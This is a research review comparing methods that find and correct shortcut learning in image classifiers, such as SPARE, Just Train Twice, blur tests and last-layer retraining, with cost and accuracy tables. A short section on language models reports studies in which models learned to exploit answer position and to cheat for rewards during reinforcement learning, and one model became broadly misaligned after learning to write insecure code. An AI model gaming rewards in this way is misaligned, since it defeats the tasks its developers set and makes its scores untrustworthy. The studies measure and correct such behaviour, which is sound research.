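The sizes of parameters and gradients depend on how a network is built, so a rule learned from one network can be worse than guessing on another. Confidence and entropy mean the same thing in both networks, and the forecast based on them worked almost as well on the second. This is encouraging for early scores, most of which also come from a network's predicted probabilities. However, all 49 fully connected runs eventually showed the damage, so the experiment can't measure the false-warning rate for that network.

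The choice of runs limits what we can conclude from this result about early scoring. Monin excluded every run in which the damage began within the first 500 steps, because the forecast needs a period of normal training for comparison. An epoch is 1,200 steps, so in the excluded runs the network came to rely on the pixel less than halfway through the first epoch. Methods such as SPARE depend on this kind of early learning.

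The forecast also extends only a sixth of an epoch ahead. It can show that damage is approaching, but it doesn't predict from the first epochs how much the finished network will rely on the shortcut, or identify the training examples responsible. Its most natural use might be to choose the scoring epoch without group labels, though nobody appears to have tried this. Monin also warns that the signal may not appear in larger networks or with imperfect correlations.

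### Looking for the examples after training

Once a large network fits every training image, the loss no longer separates the groups, but Kumar's disturbance test still does. On Waterbirds, the test blurs patches about a tenth of the image's width and flags the images for which a fully trained ResNet-50 changes its prediction.

| Group | Kind | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 7.3% |
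| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 69.6% |

The blur test flags 462 images, including 169 of the 240 conflicting ones. Its recall (the share of conflicting images it finds) is 70.4%, and its precision (the share of flagged images that are conflicting) is 36.6%. Kumar then trains a new network from the original pretrained parameters, sampling flagged and unflagged images equally often within each class.

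As a result, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, more than four-fifths of the improvement Kumar got with the true groups (85.8%). It rose this much even though the imperfect selection left the backgrounds within each class far from balanced. The flag rates imply that landbirds on water went from 5% to about 18% of the landbirds drawn, and waterbirds on land from 5% to about 27% of the waterbirds. Kumar argues that low precision matters little because giving an aligned image extra weight does less harm than missing a conflicting one. That argument would fail if many labels in the data were wrong.

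Kumar argues that the signal comes from memorisation, because the network classifies aligned images by a shared rule but fits each conflicting image through details specific to that image, which the blur destroys. A simpler possibility is that the test works because the shortcut on Waterbirds survives blurring better than the core feature does. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but preserves the green of a forest, so even a network that had properly learned to recognise a gull would change its answer if it could no longer see the gull and had to rely on the forest. The test might fail on a shortcut made of fine detail, such as Monin's pixel, because the blur would remove the shortcut instead.

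The experiment covers one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar hasn't tried other amounts of blur or run other methods under the same conditions. But two other results suggest that the groups remain separable after training. Jo and colleagues computed POTER's weights from the features of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds for 300 epochs, and worst-group accuracy was 91.0%, almost the same as with features from before that training. GEORGE, which clusters features at the end of training, found 85.4% of the conflicting images in Yang and colleagues' test on Restricted ImageNet, more than Just Train Twice but fewer than SPARE.

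Scores based on loss or misclassification must be computed early in training, but the network retains the underlying information afterwards. This weakens the claim that conflicting examples must be found early. There is still a practical reason to look early, because a signal that appears only after training can't change the run that produced it. Kumar's preliminary results suggest that the blur signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints, so the same test would probably not work at epoch 2.

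### Language models and reward models

No 2025 or 2026 study of language models appears to measure directly whether a training example's score in the first steps of fine-tuning predicts how much the finished model relies on a shortcut. The closest test concerns reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to rate the one people prefer more highly. They can learn shortcuts such as length, tone or formatting.

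Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, score each pair by editing the preferred response to neutralise features of this kind while keeping its content. The score s is the average change in the reward model's margin between the two responses, plus a penalty if the model now prefers the other one. In the experiments, the pair's weight is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

so pairs whose ranking depends on surface features count for less. Liu, Miao and colleagues varied when they computed the scores for a model with four billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. In the hard comparisons, surface features are a less reliable guide to quality.

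| When the scores are computed | All comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Occasionally after the warm-up | 70.6% | 44.1% |
| Throughout training after the warm-up | 73.1% | 50.0% |

Fixed early scores did worse than no scores, and accuracy rose steadily as the scores were updated more often. Liu, Miao and colleagues conclude that the model's dependence on surface features changes during training, so old scores penalise reliable pairs and miss pairs that become a problem later. The image results, where a single score at epoch 1 or 2 was often enough, may therefore not carry over. The evidence is indirect, because Liu, Miao and colleagues compare final accuracy and don't report how well each pair's early score matched its later one. The warm-up also lasted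 only 5% of training, which may have been too short for the scores to become reliable.

Two studies of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, also found that the starting model is a poor guide to when shortcut use will begin. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models trained on questions where the position of an option gave away the answer. Many shifted towards choosing option A, a habit the original models didn't have. How quickly the habit appeared and how strong it became varied between models and random seeds. *SimHack* (2026) attempts to forecast when a model will start to earn rewards by cheating in at least half of its attempts. The starting model's behaviour was not enough to forecast this, because changing the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the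 number of attempts could alter the outcome.

Other work measures only the finished model. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on data where the shortcut was present at a rate of 10% or 90%. The higher rate often, but not always, made the models worse. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) finds an unwanted trait without labels by taking the dominant direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The method then fine-tunes the original model again while blocking changes in that direction. In a model that had become broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code, this removed the misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the task. The method extracts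 the direction only from the last checkpoint of the first run, so the experiment doesn't show how much earlier it would have been visible.

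## Cost and accuracy beside two-stage pipelines

Scoring examples in the first epochs avoids a long first training run, but that run is often a small part of a method's total cost. As a multiple of one ordinary training run, the compute a method needs is roughly

C = K × (s + m)

where s is the length of the scoring run as a share of an ordinary run, m is the size of the final network's training set relative to the original, and K is the number of settings the user tries. The formula assumes that the final network trains for the usual number of epochs. If the method needs group labels, somebody also has to spend time producing them. Early scoring reduces only s.

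### Running times on Waterbirds

Yang and colleagues timed SPARE on Waterbirds against ordinary training, Just Train Twice, Correct-n-Contrast and SSA. Correct-n-Contrast trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to produce similar features for images of the same class that the first classifies differently. SSA learns to recognise the shortcut from a small set of images with group labels, then predicts the group labels of the rest.

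| Method | Time | Relative to ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1h 12m | 1.0 | 62.6% |
| SPARE | 1h 16m | 1.1 | 91.6% |
| SSA | 2h 15m | 1.9 | not given |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 4h 25m | 3.7 | 88.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 9h 5m | 7.6 | 83.1% |

SPARE took 76 minutes, about a seventh of the 545 minutes Just Train Twice took and only four minutes more than ordinary training. Ordinary training ran 300 epochs in 72 minutes, or about 14 seconds per epoch, so SPARE's two scoring epochs account for at most half a minute of the difference. Clustering took 0.07 seconds. The rest could come from the weighted sampling or from the hardware, because Yang and colleagues ran each experiment on one of three types of GPU and don't say which.

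Most of Just Train Twice's long running time comes from training its second network. The first network trains for 60 epochs at 14 seconds each, which takes about 14 minutes. Liu and colleagues report an error set of about 257 images, and 100 copies of each make the second network's training set 6.3 times as large, so its 300 epochs would take about seven and a half hours. The estimated total is 7h 48m, reasonably close to the measured 9h 5m, and the first network accounts for 3% of that estimate.

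Most of SPARE's speed advantage therefore comes from changing the sampling probabilities instead of copying images. A version of Just Train Twice that did the same, with the usual number of draws per epoch, should take about an hour and a half. But its second network would make about a sixth as many updates, and Yang and colleagues don't test whether it would be as accurate.

CelebA shows this even more clearly, because Just Train Twice stops its first network there after a single epoch, as early as SPARE does. The first network misclassifies about a tenth of the training images, and the method includes each of those 50 times. The new training set is

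0.9 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

times the size of the original, or about 960,000 images instead of 162,770. The scoring epoch adds only 2% of an ordinary run of 50 epochs.

The abstract of the SPARE paper describes the method as "up to 12x faster" than its rivals. This figure matches the top of the range that Yang and colleagues give for Correct-n-Contrast, which they say takes 2 to 12 times as much computation as ordinary training, depending on the dataset. They calculate these multiples from the training of the first network and the number of examples the second one processes, not from the running times above. At 12 times the computation of ordinary training, Correct-n-Contrast would have taken more than 14 hours on Waterbirds, so the 12 presumably comes from another dataset.

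The accuracy gain of up to 21.1 points in the same sentence of the abstract is SPARE's lead over Just Train Twice on UrbanCars. Yang and colleagues could not get Correct-n-Contrast to run on that dataset, so no single method was both 12 times slower and 21.1 points less accurate than SPARE. EIIL is listed as needing the same amount of training as SPARE but is less accurate, reaching 83.5% on Waterbirds.

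### What a separate scoring run adds

Pruning methods usually score examples with one network and then train another from scratch. In Mulchandani and Kim's experiments, the scoring run adds 1% to the training time on Waterbirds (1 epoch, compared with 100 for the full run), 2% on Hard ImageNet (1 of 50), 6.25% on CIFAR-10 (10 of 160), 25% on MultiNLI (5 of 20) and 40% on CelebA (10 of 25). These figures exclude the single pass over the data to compute the scores, which takes less compute than an epoch of training.

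Pruning also shortens each later epoch. If the number of epochs stays the same, scoring and pruned training together take less than an ordinary run when the share of images deleted exceeds the share of a run spent on scoring. The total is 0.82 of an ordinary run after deleting the hardest 20% of Hard ImageNet, but 1.3 ordinary runs after deleting 10% of CelebA. Averaging the scores over ten networks, as Paul and colleagues did, would make scoring CelebA take as long as four full runs.

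The two-score method of Fazla and Hashemi takes more compute, about 2.1 ordinary training runs in total, including 1.1 for scoring. They argue that the method is much more scalable than other debiasing methods because users can reuse the selected images. Training ten final networks on the same images lowers the average to 1.11 runs per network. But SPARE takes about 1.06 runs per network, based on the running times above, so the two-score method would have to reuse its images for about 20 networks to match it.

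Kumar's blur test examines a fully trained network and takes two forward passes per image, which is less computation than one training epoch. Using it therefore requires one new training run if a trained classifier is already available, and two otherwise.

### Tuning and labels

All of these figures are for one run with the settings already chosen. Trying eight settings for SPARE takes about ten hours, longer than a single run of Just Train Twice with known settings.

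SPARE is faster to tune because much of the tuning happens before the main run. Yang and colleagues choose the scoring epoch by clustering the validation images during the first one or two epochs and checking how well the clusters recover the true groups. With Just Train Twice, one has to train the second network to the end to judge a stopping epoch or a number of copies. Suppose one tunes both methods over two learning rates and two penalties on large parameters, the ranges in the SPARE paper, and also tries three stopping epochs and three numbers of copies for Just Train Twice. SPARE then needs four runs, or about five hours, while Just Train Twice needs 36, or nearly two weeks on one GPU.

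Some of SPARE's settings still seem to involve judgement. Yang and colleagues state that the silhouette score determines the exponent λ without further tuning, but for scores below 0.9 their rule narrows λ only to "2 or 3". One class in Waterbirds scored 0.758 and got λ = 3, while one in CelebA scored 0.757 and got λ = 2.

The need for group labels matters more than the number of runs. Both methods use group-labelled validation images for tuning, and Kumar points out that this brings back the supervision they were meant to avoid.

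At ten seconds an image, labelling the backgrounds of all 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take about 13 hours. Labelling the 119 validation images that were enough to tune Just Train Twice would take 20 minutes, compared with hours of GPU time, but the Waterbirds validation set was deliberately built with many rare combinations of bird and background. In a random sample with the proportions of the training set, only 1.2% of images show a waterbird on land, so 119 images would contain one or two. Finding 20 such images would mean labelling about 1,700, which would take nearly five hours.

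### Retraining only the last layer

Anyone with some group labels could use them for last-layer retraining instead of tuning. This method assumes that the network has learned the core feature but that its final layer gives too much weight to the shortcut (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

This takes very little compute. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a balanced set has 224. One pass through the frozen network turns each image into 2,048 features, and fitting a two-class layer to these takes moments. A user who already has an ordinary network doesn't need a second training run.

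This low-compute method comes close to SPARE on Waterbirds, where Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% when the balanced set comes from the training data. It does much worse on their other datasets, with 80.1% on CelebA (90.3% for SPARE) and 44.5% on UrbanCars (76.9% for SPARE). UrbanCars has two shortcuts and therefore eight groups, and the smallest contain only about ten images each, so a balanced set has about 80 images.

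The paper that introduced last-layer retraining recommends using a balanced set that the network has not trained on. This avoids fitting the new layer to images that the network has memorised, but it uses up scarce images in which the shortcut conflicts with the label. On Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi list 92.1% for a version that uses labelled validation images, slightly above the 91.91% for their own method.

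Labelling the 224 images takes extra time because somebody has to find the rare ones first. Collecting all 56 waterbirds on land means checking all 1,113 waterbirds, and collecting 56 landbirds on water means checking about 1,120 landbirds. At ten seconds an image, that takes over six hours. An early score could shorten the search. Just Train Twice's error set of about 257 images contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and a person could check the whole set in three-quarters of an hour. This combination would use early scores only to choose which images to label, so mistakes in the scores would waste some time but would not affect the training weights.

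### Baselines that differ by 24 points

The methods can't be ranked by comparing accuracies across papers, because the papers report different results even for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training is 57.3% according to Kumar, 62.6% according to Yang and colleagues, and 74.8% according to Mulchandani and Kim. Fazla and Hashemi report 81.2% for a version that gives the two classes equal weight. The table therefore compares each paper's main method with its own baseline.

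| Method | Baseline | With the method | Gain in points | Share of worst-group errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur test and rebalancing | 57.3% | 80.8% | 23.5 | 55% |
| SPARE | 62.6% | 91.6% | 29.0 | 78% |
| Pruning with group labels | 74.8% | 90.9% | 16.1 | 64% |
| Two-score method | 81.2% | 91.9% | 10.8 | 57% |

The two-score method has the highest final accuracy but the smallest gain over its baseline. Neither measure ranks the methods fairly, because a method that starts from a strong baseline has less room to improve, and a high final accuracy may come largely from training settings that would have helped any method.

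Class balancing alone can't explain Fazla and Hashemi's high baseline. Yang and colleagues also tried it and got 62.8%, only 0.2 points above their figure for ordinary training. The explanation must lie in other settings, which vary a lot between papers. For example, Mulchandani and Kim trained on Waterbirds for 100 epochs with randomly altered images, while SPARE trained for 300 epochs with a learning rate ten times lower and a 100 times stronger penalty on large parameters.

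Papers also don't always calculate average accuracy the same way. For ordinary training, Kumar reports overall accuracy of 85.8%, while the SPARE paper reports 97.3%. Kumar seems to count every test image equally. Weighting Kumar's group results by the training counts gives 97.0%, so the two networks are almost equally accurate on average.

The scores reported for rival methods also vary between papers, partly because researchers often copy results from earlier work. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim list 86.0%, Yang and colleagues 89.9%, and Fazla and Hashemi 91.4%. This 5.4-point spread is far larger than many of the leads used to claim the best result. Mulchandani and Kim's method, for example, is 0.6 points ahead of the next method in their table.

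Figures in the same table may not use the same measure. For UrbanCars, Yang and colleagues define worst-group accuracy as the accuracy on data like the training set minus the largest drop that the shortcuts cause. Their figures for Just Train Twice (95.9 − 40.1 = 55.8) and EIIL (95.5 − 44.9 = 50.6) follow this definition, but the table lists 76.9% for SPARE, and the definition would put it at 87.7%. If the lower number comes from a stricter measure, the table understates SPARE's lead on this dataset.

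### A comparison under common conditions

Running every method on the same networks and data removes most of these problems. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods this way in April 2026, under deliberately harsh conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters on each of nine datasets, then tried to repair each network with every method. The datasets include synthetic squares, faces from CelebA and microscope images of tissue. Eight of the nine have only 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each rare group.

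Two of the five methods are last-layer retraining and group DRO. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The fifth, CFKD, edits each image until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

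The table averages the results over the nine datasets. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy over the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. It also took the most resources to run, and its teacher was a second network trained on unbiased data, which a real user wouldn't have. A human teacher would have to judge four edited versions of each of the 1,000 images, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds per version.

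Last-layer retraining performed worst, but the test setup put it at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender took its balanced set from the original training images so that every method had the same data. On most datasets this set had 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was almost no error to correct. On the one dataset with 93 images in each group, last-layer retraining raised the mean accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 82.7%, the second-best result on that dataset.

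Choosing settings was unreliable for every method that used the validation set. When a rare group has only two validation images, getting one more right raises the mean accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points. On one of the CelebA datasets, the P-ClArC setting that did best on the validation images was a poor choice for the test images. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO and last-layer retraining suffered less from this because they have fewer settings to choose. Early methods with few settings should benefit for the same reason, though a scoring epoch chosen with so few labelled images could easily be wrong.

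The study doesn't test any early-scoring method. It leaves out SPARE, Sebra and pruning by EL2N, and mentions Just Train Twice only as background. It is hard to guess how well these methods would work with eight conflicting images. With perfect clusters and λ = 1, SPARE would draw each of these images about 25 times per epoch, and a network could memorise them quickly.

The omission matters most for the second half of the study, where Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with inferred ones. They used SpRAy, which groups images by the pixels that the network relied on. Its automatic clusters were almost never usable, so Delzer and Bender had to draw clusters by hand, and even that failed for hair colour in CelebA. On a version of the smile-recognition task, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender write that they know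 of no broadly applicable alternative except labelling by hand. SPARE's clusters and Just Train Twice's error set are both attempts at such an alternative, and testing them on the same datasets could show whether either finds the rare groups more reliably than SpRAy.
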